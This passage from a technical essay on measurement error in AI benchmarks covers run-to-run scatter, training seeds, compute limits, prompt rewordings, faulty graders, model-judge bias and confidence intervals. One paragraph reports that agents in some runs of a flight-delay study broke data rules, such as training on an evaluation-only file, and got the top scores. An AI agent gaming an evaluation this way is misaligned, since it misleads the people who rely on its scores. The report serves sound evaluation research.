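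Whether this much scatter matters depends on the size of the gap between the two models. With nano-agent, Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 32 points, and no plausible pair of runs would reverse their order. With R2E-Gym, Devstral-2's average is half a point higher. If both averages are right, one run of each model would put DeepSWE-preview ahead about 41% of the time. The earlier example, with scores of 82.4% and 83.6%, falls in between. If those were the two models' true benchmark accuracies, and each score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, one run of each would give the wrong order about 29% of the time.

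*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) counted such reversals. It tested ten reasoning strategies, from simply asking for an answer to searching among many partial solutions, on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. It also tested twelve models with a plain prompt. Each strategy and each model went through six benchmarks 30 times. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the leading strategy outscored its nearest rival in 77% of paired runs, and the leading model did so in 88%. A single run of each would therefore not have shown the better strategy ahead 23% of the time, or the better model 12% of the time.

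They also found that repeating the run accounted for only 1.2% of the variation in results on individual questions among strategies and 0.6% among models, which seems to conflict with this. But those figures cover only shifts that raise or lower a whole run at once. If a question comes out right in one run and wrong in the next, the change is counted in the part their analysis leaves unexplained, which is about a quarter of the total. Most of the rest comes from the benchmarks, the questions and the systems themselves. Hard questions are hard in every run, so they add a lot to the total variation without reversing any rankings.

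Averaging over hundreds of questions smooths out much of the scatter, but a company that tests agents on one job of its own doesn't get that benefit. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They ran each of six pairings of an agent with a model 52 times. Repeats of one pairing had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107 on their scale of prediction quality, while the best and worst pairings' averages were 0.0095 apart. When they compared two agents on the same model by averages of three runs, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible selections of runs.

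Some of the variation came from rule-breaking, which an average would have hidden. In ten of the 312 runs, the agent broke the rules about data, for instance by training on a file meant only for evaluation. Those ten runs included the seven highest-scoring in the study, so someone who kept only the best score would probably have picked a run that broke the rules.

Rankings can also stay mostly stable when scores vary a lot between runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, put eight agents through three rounds. It reports that the same agent's result on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, and that overall scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points. Even so, the same agents finished first, second and last in every round, and the others changed places only with agents ranked close to them.

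### Stable scores that hide unstable tasks

A model can score about the same on every run while solving different tasks. In 2024, the developers of SWE-agent, an early coding agent, ran it six times with GPT-4 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, and it scored between 17.3% and 18.7% each time. No run solved more than 56 tasks, but together the six runs solved 98 different ones. Current models solve far more tasks of this kind.

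A model's score can stay nearly the same between runs while many of its answers change, because changes on separate questions mostly cancel. Suppose a model always gets 362 of 500 questions right, always gets 38 wrong, and gets each of the other 100 right half the time. Its expected score is 412, or 82.4%. The number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, or one percentage point. Yet about 50 answers will switch between right and wrong from one run to the next.

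The same formula limits the scatter. Even if all 500 questions were independent coin tosses, the standard deviation would be only 2.2 points. With 100 questions it would be 5 points, so scores on small benchmarks vary more. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, gives results from three runs of each model on each benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The most variable benchmark had only 100 questions, and its standard deviation averaged 3.1 points.

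Two recent tests show that a model's overall score can vary little between runs whether or not its results on individual tasks are consistent. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of GLM-5.1 had an average quality index of 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. The agent passed 15 of the 32 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted each of 50 tasks with ordinary desktop software five times. It fully completed 42 of them in every run, six in none, and two in only some.

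*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares recorded benchmark results with fresh repeats. On the repeats, agents did worse on tasks they had originally passed and better on tasks they had originally failed, and the two changes nearly cancelled in the average. Any single list of failures includes some unstable tasks on which the agent was unlucky, so a developer who changes something and reruns only the failed tasks will tend to see an improvement even if the change did nothing.

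### When the computer is part of the test

The memory and speed of the computer an agent works on can affect the agent's score. In Terminal-Bench, an agent carries out tasks by typing commands. Each attempt runs in a container, a sealed-off part of a machine with its own share of memory and processor time. The system guarantees the container a certain amount of memory and shuts it down if it goes over a limit.

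Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard. Anthropic's engineers had set the resource limit equal to the guaranteed amount, so a momentary spike in memory use could end an attempt. They then ran one Claude model on the same tasks at six resource levels, from exactly what the benchmark specified to no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest limit, a gap that chance alone would produce less than once in a hundred times.

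Between the specified resources and three times that amount, failures of the computing system fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of attempts, but the score changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times the specified amount, these failures fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4, because the extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible before. For example, one task requires fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models start by installing a large set of standard data-science packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

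Anthropic concludes that two agents with different resources and time limits "aren't taking the same test". This is surely right for the upper part of the range. A tight limit rewards economical methods and a loose one rewards heavy use of tools, so the two scores estimate different quantities, and more repetitions would not make them converge.

The lower part of the range is harder to classify as random or systematic deviation. Whether a memory spike ends a particular attempt is a matter of chance, so its effect looks random. But a crash can only lower a score, so if crashes spoil attempts that would have succeeded, the average of many runs will settle below the true value. The average effect is then a systematic deviation, even though each crash is random. On Terminal-Bench, this effect was small.

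The timing of repeated runs also matters. Anthropic noticed, without measuring it, that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly at busy times. Averaging ten runs from one busy evening would not remove this effect, because all ten would share it. Spreading the runs over different days and hours would mostly average it out.

The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. When Anthropic gave agents five times the usual memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, the score rose by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends treating leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards with scepticism until the setups are documented and matched.

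Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since acted on the problem. Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks for version 2.1, and success rates rose most on tasks that agents had been failing because of outdated software, unsuitable resources or faulty instructions. For version 4.0, the maintainers followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with a large surplus of resources and then choosing a setting that did not affect the final scores. They also gave agents eight hours for each task. Under the new version numbering, a change in resources counts as a new major version and requires everyone to run the test again, while a change to the grader alone only requires regrading old attempts.

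That rule treats the machine as part of what the benchmark measures, which seems right. Even under that rule, though, limits that leave one model plenty of room may constrain another. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit, and it used 21.6 billion tokens on the leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

Sometimes the computing system limits which tasks a model is tested on. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. If an agent solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would have solved.

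### Answering seeds and training seeds

All the repetitions so far used a finished model. They differed only in the answering seed, which controls the random choice of tokens, and in whatever changed in the surroundings. Training also uses random numbers, which set the starting values of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the order in which the model sees its training data. A training seed fixes those choices, so changing the seed produces a different model from the same recipe.

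Someone deciding whether to buy a released model can ignore the training seed, because everyone gets the same weights. But a researcher who says a new training method adds 3 points is making a claim about every model the method might produce. Testing one of those models a hundred times can measure its score precisely, but cannot show that the next model would be as good.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models (trained finished models further on specialised data) to reason in Greek. Accuracy hardly improved, so they built five more sets of training data. Late in the project, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or method they had been trying to interpret. They compare repeating the training to measuring the same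 object twice to learn how precise the ruler is.

The low score came mainly from logic questions, and that model also failed to give its final answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. This looks more like an occasional bad outcome than ordinary scatter. Three models are too few to estimate the scatter precisely. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, but even if training results follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 2 to 28 points.

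In other work the differences were much smaller. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports three training seeds for models that learned to write code by trial and error. The standard deviations were about half a point or less for models with 32 billion weights, and 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion weights, each trained from scratch, averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5%. The method under study added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points to those scores, so a single seed would have given nearly the right answer. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which has AI agents try to improve a small model, falls in between. Most of its standard deviations over three seeds were 1 to 3 points, but one reached 6.9. Researchers therefore can't assume that their own results will vary as much or as little as someone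 else's. Where the variation is large, small gains are also hard to confirm. *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that, at the variation it measured, confirming a 2-point gain would take about a hundred training seeds for each method.

How much variation a researcher sees also depends on which stage of training they repeat. Developers usually pretrain a model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) varied the seeds of both stages and traced 89.9% of the variation in the final results to the pretraining seed. Repeating only the fine-tuning of one pretrained model would have missed most of that variation. When the experimenters combined the starting weights of one seed with the data order of another, a seed's original score predicted almost nothing about how either part would perform in the new combination,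 so no one could have used that score to pick out good starting weights or a good data order.

Developers can rarely repeat the pretraining of a large model. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls this too expensive and proposes instead measuring the scatter among scores from the last few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. This requires no extra training, but the checkpoints all share the same starting weights and data order, so their scatter can't reveal an unlucky seed. For the largest models, a claim that a new pretraining method is better therefore usually rests on one model trained each way, plus any repeated runs the developer could afford on smaller models.

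## Changing the prompt and the grader

Repeating a test can't reveal a fault in the prompt or the grader, because the fault affects every run. To measure its effect, a tester has to change the prompt and test the model again, or have a different grader mark the same answers.

### Typos, padding and rewordings

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of established benchmarks in ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. Some changes affected individual words, such as adding typos, deleting small words like "of", or running words together. Others padded the text with five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end, or added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. The researchers also had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions.

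Each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, but the questions nearly always still made sense. A model judge checked 2,400 examples of the changes most likely to alter the meaning and found only five that spoiled the question.

The table gives average losses in percentage points over six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind of change, the average uses the one that lowered the score most on each benchmark.

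| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added material | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The largest loss was just over 21 points, for one small model given the worst padding. Word-level changes lowered every model's score by at least 6 points. Paraphrases lowered every model's score except GPT-5's by about a point or less, although GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by tidying their language as it paraphrased them. Reasoning helped only a little. When Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step before answering, its average loss across three word-level changes fell from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

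Romanou and colleagues also ranked six models with public weights before and after each change, and a single change altered the order in 63% of cases. That figure treats a swap between two neighbours the same as a complete reshuffle, so the rank correlation is more informative. It is 1 when two rankings of the six models are identical and 0.94 when two neighbours are swapped. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks lowered the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67 when the prompt contained no worked examples, about as much as moving one model three places would. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation lowered it to between 0.87 and 0.91.

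Layout can matter as well. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images and found that double brackets around the option labels lowered accuracy by 6 points. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that the effect of such changes depends on the model, the questions and the kind of change, so no single figure can describe how robust a model is to them.

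Whether these losses count as errors in the score depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the tester wants to know how well a model answers carefully written questions, a test full of typos measures something else. If the model's users type quickly on their phones, the clean benchmark overstates how well the model will answer them, though few of them will misspell half their words.

### Single answers and averages

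Romanou and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. Let *p* be the share of prompt variants under which the model answers a particular question correctly. The variance of the individual right and wrong answers has two parts. The variance of *p* between questions reflects difficulty, and the average of *p*(1 − *p*) reflects sensitivity to the prompt. If *p* is 1 for some questions and 0 for all the others, the second part is zero and all the variation comes from difficulty.

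By this measure, the prompt accounted for about half of the variance in most of the models with public weights and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once, so they can't separate the prompt's effect from variation between runs of the same prompt, and they treat the prompt's share as an upper bound. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that many prompt studies treat one answer as representative of everything a prompt would produce, and so may overestimate the prompt's effect.

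In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested three models on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, using four wordings of the instructions. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% with the worst wording to 85.3% with the best. Everything involving the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance, whereas Brittlebench attributes more than half of the variance on MMLU to the prompt.

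Part of the explanation is that Messing's changes were much milder. The four wordings changed the instructions but not the questions, options or answer format. Brittlebench's results for paraphrases suggest that such changes have little effect on most models' scores.

The two shares also describe different quantities, since Brittlebench's concerns single answers and Messing's concerns the average score. Suppose a model gets 320 of 500 questions right under every wording, gets 20 wrong under every wording, and gets each of the other 160 right under half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 80%, and half of the variance in its single answers comes from the prompt. But if the answers to those 160 questions change independently, most of the changes cancel, and the score's standard deviation across wordings is only about 1.3 points.

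Messing averages over four wordings as well as 200 questions, so the changes between wordings average out over both, while the differences in difficulty average out only over the questions. In the example, this would reduce the prompt's share from 50% to 20%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the milder wordings and from Messing's eight repetitions of each condition, which made it possible to separate the prompt's effect from run-to-run variation.

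So both results can be right. Rewording a single question may well change the model's answer, even if sensible rewordings hardly change a benchmark average.

### Correct answers that the grader misses

Some apparent sensitivity to the prompt comes from the grader. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on each of six benchmarks. A common way to grade multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the options and count the most probable one as its answer, without using a written response. If a new template leads the model to begin with "The answer is", the probability of an immediate "B" may be a poor guide to which option it would have chosen.

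With this method, Gemma-2, a small Google model, scored from 25% to 90% on a set of school science questions, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Hua and colleagues then had the models write out their answers and used another model to judge whether each one matched the answer key. The standard deviation fell to half a point. For the four models with public weights, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

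That comparison changes two things at once, because the models also got to write an answer. The MATH benchmark is a cleaner test because the models wrote out their answers under both methods. Its ordinary grader already recognized equivalent mathematical expressions, and rankings were as stable with it as with the model judge. Careful rules can therefore work as well as a model judge, at least when they can cover the different ways of writing a correct answer.

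Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of grading. Their evidence supports this more strongly for averages and rankings than for single answers. They had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. On GPQA-Diamond this fell to 52%, so nearly half the questions were answered correctly under some templates and wrongly under others. Rigid matching can't explain those changes, because people did the marking.

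A model judge may also introduce its own instability. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that if using a judge makes scores less sensitive to a benchmark's prompts, researchers still have to measure the judge's own sensitivity.

### Faulty tests and answer keys

Rule-based graders give the same verdict every time, which makes their mistakes easy to overlook. Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software* and found defects that led to the revision of 28 of its 89 tasks. The instructions for one task, about speeding up a database query, asked for PostgreSQL, but the tests expected the output of Spark SQL, a different database language, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

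Correcting the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the old and new versions. A fault that lowers every agent's score by about the same amount has little effect on their ranking, but it makes each score a poor estimate of how many such tasks the agent can do. According to Terminal-Bench, every task in the corrected version has been solved at least once, so the tasks that had looked too hard for every agent had gone unsolved for other reasons.

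*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026) compared graders with experts on four benchmarks for agents that use software tools. Three experts examined the agent's complete record on each of 496 tasks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92. Error rates were 10% and 20% on the two benchmarks with rule-based graders, and 13% and 31% on the two with model judges.

In one of the rule-based tests, a customer asked an agent to cancel two flight reservations and state the total cost of the remaining ones. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and reported $708. The grader failed this answer because it checked for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent simply transferred the customer to a person. The grader passed this because it checked the state of the database, which was expected to be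 unchanged.

On that benchmark, the grader wrongly failed eight of 112 tasks and wrongly passed three. These mistakes partly cancel, so the score was only about 4.5 points too low, although almost 10% of the verdicts were wrong. The net error matters to a tester who uses only the score, but all eleven mistakes affect a developer who studies individual failures to improve an agent.

### Marking the same answers twice

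A model judge can grade the same work differently each time. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench, one of the four benchmarks, 23 times with the same agent and the same 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The agent redid the tasks in each run, so its work could vary, and so could both grading steps. A model first wrote a list of points to check for each task, then judged the agent's work against that list, so one run might have applied a stricter list than another.

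These runs can't show how much of the scatter came from the agent and how much from the judge, but the total is surprisingly large. If every task had a fixed chance of success and the tasks varied independently, the standard deviation would be at most 4.7 points for an average of 69.4%. An estimate from 23 runs is rough, and the true value could be below that limit. But most benchmarks have many tasks that an agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails, which should keep the scatter well below the limit. Something may have shifted the results of many tasks in the same direction in some runs.

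To isolate the judge's effect, the tester has to save the answers and grade them again. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) did this in October 2026 with Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult coding and mathematics prompts. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. It saw each pair in both orders, to reduce any preference for whichever answer came first, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts. The judge was a fixed version of the model, run at temperature zero.

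In three identical runs, GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, 21.2% of the prompts had a different result (win, loss or tie) between any two runs. Between the first and second runs, 105 prompts changed, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of its rival, so the overall score changed little. Even so, the three runs would have put GPT-4.1 mini in 11th, 7th and 11th place on a leaderboard of 28 models, because several others had nearly the same score.

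Yorke chose two models with similar scores, which produces many close comparisons. When the original verdict was a tie, it changed on a repeat 43% of the time, compared with about 5% when one answer was clearly preferred. A comparison between a strong model and a weak one should be much more stable.

Changing the judge's instructions had effects that the total didn't always reveal:

| Change from the usual set-up | Change in score | Prompts with a different outcome | Outcomes that change when the new set-up is repeated |
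|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 point | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Put accuracy before other qualities | −0.5 | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Give a verdict without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% | 5.6% |

The judge's verdicts were far more repeatable when the instructions asked for no reasoning and left out several other steps. It also called many more ties, 43.5% instead of 18.5%. Yorke had no correct verdicts for comparison and can't say which set-up was more accurate, so the greater consistency is no reason to prefer these instructions. In an earlier experiment, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge moved the score by only 0.2 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of the prompts.

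Repeating each judgement and taking a majority vote reduces the scatter, but the result can still depend on the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of closely matched answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and it took 11 trials to have a 95% chance of matching the majority from all 50. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, and the two judges agreed on only 76% of the pairs.

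### Consistent judges with a bias

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models each marked 977 Portuguese essays three times, using the rules of ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 1,000 points. On average, the most lenient model gave 30 points more than the human markers and the harshest gave 189 fewer, a range of 219 points.

All twelve judges had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether a judge tends to give higher marks to the essays that people mark higher. It doesn't change if the judge takes 100 points off every essay, so a tester who chose a judge by correlation wouldn't see the difference in harshness. On a set of English essays, each marked by two trained people, their averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages covered 15% to 33% of it.

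When a judge marked the same essay repeatedly, its marks had a typical standard deviation of about 43 points. Averaging a hundred repetitions would reduce this random variation to about 4 points, but the harshest judge's average would still be 189 points below the human marks, because repetition doesn't correct a consistent bias.

The human marks on the Portuguese essays came from practice websites and may themselves contain errors. Sunkavalli measured the judges' harshness relative to these marks, so such errors could change the figure of 189. They would not affect the range of 219 points, which depends only on how the judges' marks differ from one another.

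A statistic calculated from one judge's verdicts won't reveal the judge's bias either. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a measure from educational testing of how consistently the items on a test rank the people who take it. KR-20 was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and verdicts with no errors. In simulations with the judge's actual error rate, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

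KR-20 couldn't isolate the judge's effect because nothing about the judge varied. To assess the judge, a tester needs answers with known correct verdicts, or results from several judges or wordings. When checked against correct verdicts, Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. A model graded this way would get too high a score.

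### Why more questions don't help

Messing's safety results show how much the choice of judge can matter. AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit that also funded Messing's study. Its graders decide whether a model's response to a risky request is acceptable. Messing had three model judges assess 141 responses from four AI models. The judges rated about 94% of the responses safe and disagreed mainly over borderline cases.

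The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score. Disagreements between judges that varied by response added 16.7%, and differences in how the wording of the instructions affected each judge added 12.4%. The wording's overall effect was below 0.5%. Three judges are too few for a precise estimate, but when Messing left out each one in turn, the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83%.

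A simplified version of Messing's formula shows what can reduce this variance. For a test with *N* questions, *V* prompts and *M* judges, the variance of the average score is

*A*/*N* + *B*/*V* + *C*/*M* + *D*/(*NV*) + *E*/(*NM*) + smaller terms.

Here *A* is the variance between questions, *B* the variance between the prompts' average effects, and *C* the variance between the judges' average effects. *D* and *E* describe how much the effect of changing the prompt or judge varies between questions. Adding questions reduces every term with *N* in the denominator but does not change *B*/*V* or *C*/*M*. With one prompt and one judge, those two terms equal *B* and *C*.

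Suppose the judges' averages have a standard deviation of 2 points and the prompt has no effect. With 500 questions and a score of 82.4%, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the combined standard error is 2.6 points. With 50,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gives 0.17 points, which is what a tester who ignored the judge would report, but the combined standard error is still 2.0 points.

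The interval then becomes less trustworthy as the test grows. Messing showed this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Three judges scored 4,676 of these comparisons, each using five wordings of its instructions, and Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations as the value to estimate. Ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained that value reasonably often with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time because they had narrowed around one judge's scores.

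Spending on varied prompt wordings and judges can reduce error more than spending the same amount on repeated judgements. Messing estimates that using three wordings and three judges on AILuminate would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and repeating each judgement eight times would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

### Whether prompts and judges form a population

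The formula divides the variance between prompts by the number of prompts, which makes sense if those prompts are like random draws from a larger collection. Messing makes this assumption explicitly. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) similarly treats three ways of prompting as samples from a wider set of common strategies. In practice, developers write prompts themselves, copy them from earlier papers or ask a model for paraphrases, so the prompts aren't random draws.

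One argument for treating testers' choices of wording as random draws is that the effect of a wording is hard to predict. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tried five wordings of the instructions for model judges. None was best on every dataset, and wordings with closer meanings did not produce more similar scores. In repeated resamples of the data, the default wording agreed best with people in only 5% to 24% of the samples, while one picked at random would do so 20% of the time. If testers choose wordings without looking at the scores, their choices may therefore vary much as random draws would, but not if they try several and publish the best result.

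Under this assumption, someone must also decide which prompts belong to the collection, and that decision can determine the conclusion. Messing originally had a fifth wording for MMLU. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the models wrote longer answers, and many were cut off. Messing excluded it because it changed the answer format. Including it, and counting the unfinished answers as wrong, would have raised the share of the variance due to prompt wording from 2.7% to 70%.

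Excluding it was reasonable for a study of rewordings, since a cut-off answer is weak evidence of what the model knows. But a company whose staff write their own prompts may care a lot about what happens when they forget to specify a format. It could test the model on a random sample of its staff's real prompts. Because the sample would come from an actual population, the usual statistics would apply.

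Judges are harder to think of this way. Only a few models are good enough to judge, testers choose among them deliberately, and judges trained in similar ways may share the same faults. Of Sunkavalli's twelve judges, eleven were harsher than the human markers. The average of all twelve was 88 points too low by the human standard, so adding similar judges would make the average steadier but would not remove the error. Messing treats judges as deliberate choices for similar reasons. But the formula still allows for other judges the tester might have used, so the interval is too wide for someone interested only in the three that took part.

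Whether a deviation is random or systematic therefore depends on what changes between repetitions. If one laboratory always uses the same metre stick, the stick's error is systematic. If a hundred laboratories each use their own stick, the errors vary and the average is better than most of the single results, though the average will still be wrong if the factory made every stick too short. The same applies to prompts and judges. A tester who has used just one prompt or judge can estimate its effect only by Type B evaluation, from other people's experiments or from judgement.

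Sunkavalli used essays that people had already marked to estimate each judge's average harshness, then corrected for it. With 100 such essays, the judges' typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160. One harsh judge had failed 56% of all the essays despite passing marks from people, and the correction reduced this to 10%. The corrected judge also passed 16% that the human marks would have failed, because it disagreed with people about particular essays as well as about the general standard. The correction applies only to the version of the judge that the tester checked. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the average mark for the same essays fell by 133 points.

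## Calculating an interval and comparing two models

Suppose model A takes a 500-question benchmark once, marked with an answer key, and answers 350 questions correctly, a score of 70%. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) showed how to put an interval around such a score with formulas that other sciences had long used. Much of the later work on AI scores builds on that paper.

Miller treats the questions as random draws from a much larger population that nobody has seen in full. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the individual marks divided by the square root of the number of questions. When every mark is 0 or 1, the formula for a score *p* on *n* questions is

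√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 66.0% to 74.0%. The 95% means that if many testers drew their own questions and calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, as long as the assumptions held. According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, a second estimate of the same precision lands inside the first one's interval only 83% of the time, because both estimates are uncertain.

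### Splitting the variance

The 0.21 in the formula (0.7 × 0.3) is the variance of a single mark. Marks vary because some questions are harder than others, and also because the model may get the same question right in one run and wrong in the next. By the law of total variance, these two parts add up to the whole. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model answers question *i* correctly, then

*p*(1 − *p*) = variance of *pᵢ* between questions + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*).

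Suppose that model A's variance of 0.21 consists of 0.15 between questions and 0.06 between runs. For a model that always gave the same answers, the whole 0.21 would be between questions, and for a model with a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, it would all be between runs. All three models would get the same standard error from a single run.

A tester needs at least two runs to estimate the split. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the share of runs in which the model got each question right. With five runs, a question answered correctly four times contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.20 to the run-to-run part, and a question with the same result every time contributes nothing. The average of these contributions over all the questions estimates the run-to-run part, the 0.06. The variance of the shares, minus a fifth of that average,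 estimates the between-question part, the 0.15. The subtraction removes the luck that remains in a share based on five runs.

A tester could also take the standard deviation of the five total scores, but five numbers give a very rough estimate. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) simulated 100 questions answered five times by coin toss. The estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual questions. The question-by-question method assumes that luck on one question is independent of luck on the others. This is reasonable for answering seeds, but Wang notes that it fails for training seeds, which can make a model better or worse at many questions together. The method would also miss the effect of a slow evening that lowered the scores for a whole run.

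### Where the school laboratory's method goes wrong

Suppose the tester runs the benchmark five times and the average is still 70%. The score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of √(0.06/500), or 1.10 points. Dividing by √5, as a physics student would for five repeated measurements, gives a standard error of 0.49 points and an interval from 69.0% to 71.0%.

That is correct for benchmark accuracy, the model's expected score on these 500 questions. For generalized accuracy, its expected score on all questions of this kind, the standard error is

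√((0.15 + 0.06/5)/500) = 0.0180, or 1.80 points,

and the interval runs from 66.5% to 73.5%. More runs would shrink only the 0.06, so the standard error could never fall below √(0.15/500), or 1.73 points. The tester who reports 0.49 is like a student who wants to know how far balls of a certain make will travel and releases the same ball five times. The scatter shows nothing about how the balls differ.

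Some published intervals cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same problems. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) ran HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, 30 times with one model and 67 times with another, until each 95% interval was at most one point wide. It states that the interval covers only repeated runs of those problems. A reader who missed this would badly underestimate the uncertainty for new problems, where a single-run score of 80% on 164 problems has an interval about 12 points wide. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench's developers for basing their intervals on run-to-run variation alone, although the benchmark has fewer than 100 tasks.

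Another mistake is to treat five runs of 500 questions as 2,500 different questions answered once each. The formula then gives √(0.21/2,500), or 0.92 points, which is about half the correct figure for generalized accuracy and nearly twice the correct figure for benchmark accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues found almost exactly this on real data. They ran 16 models five times on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The interval from pooled answers was typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. They also calculated that unlimited runs could narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most, because about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. They used a temperature of 0.3, and repetition might help more at higher temperatures.

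### The uncertainty budget

The tester used only one prompt, so its effect needs a Type B evaluation. Suppose sensible rewordings move the score with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, roughly in line with the small differences that Messing found on MMLU. The uncertainty budget for model A's generalized accuracy is then as follows, in points:

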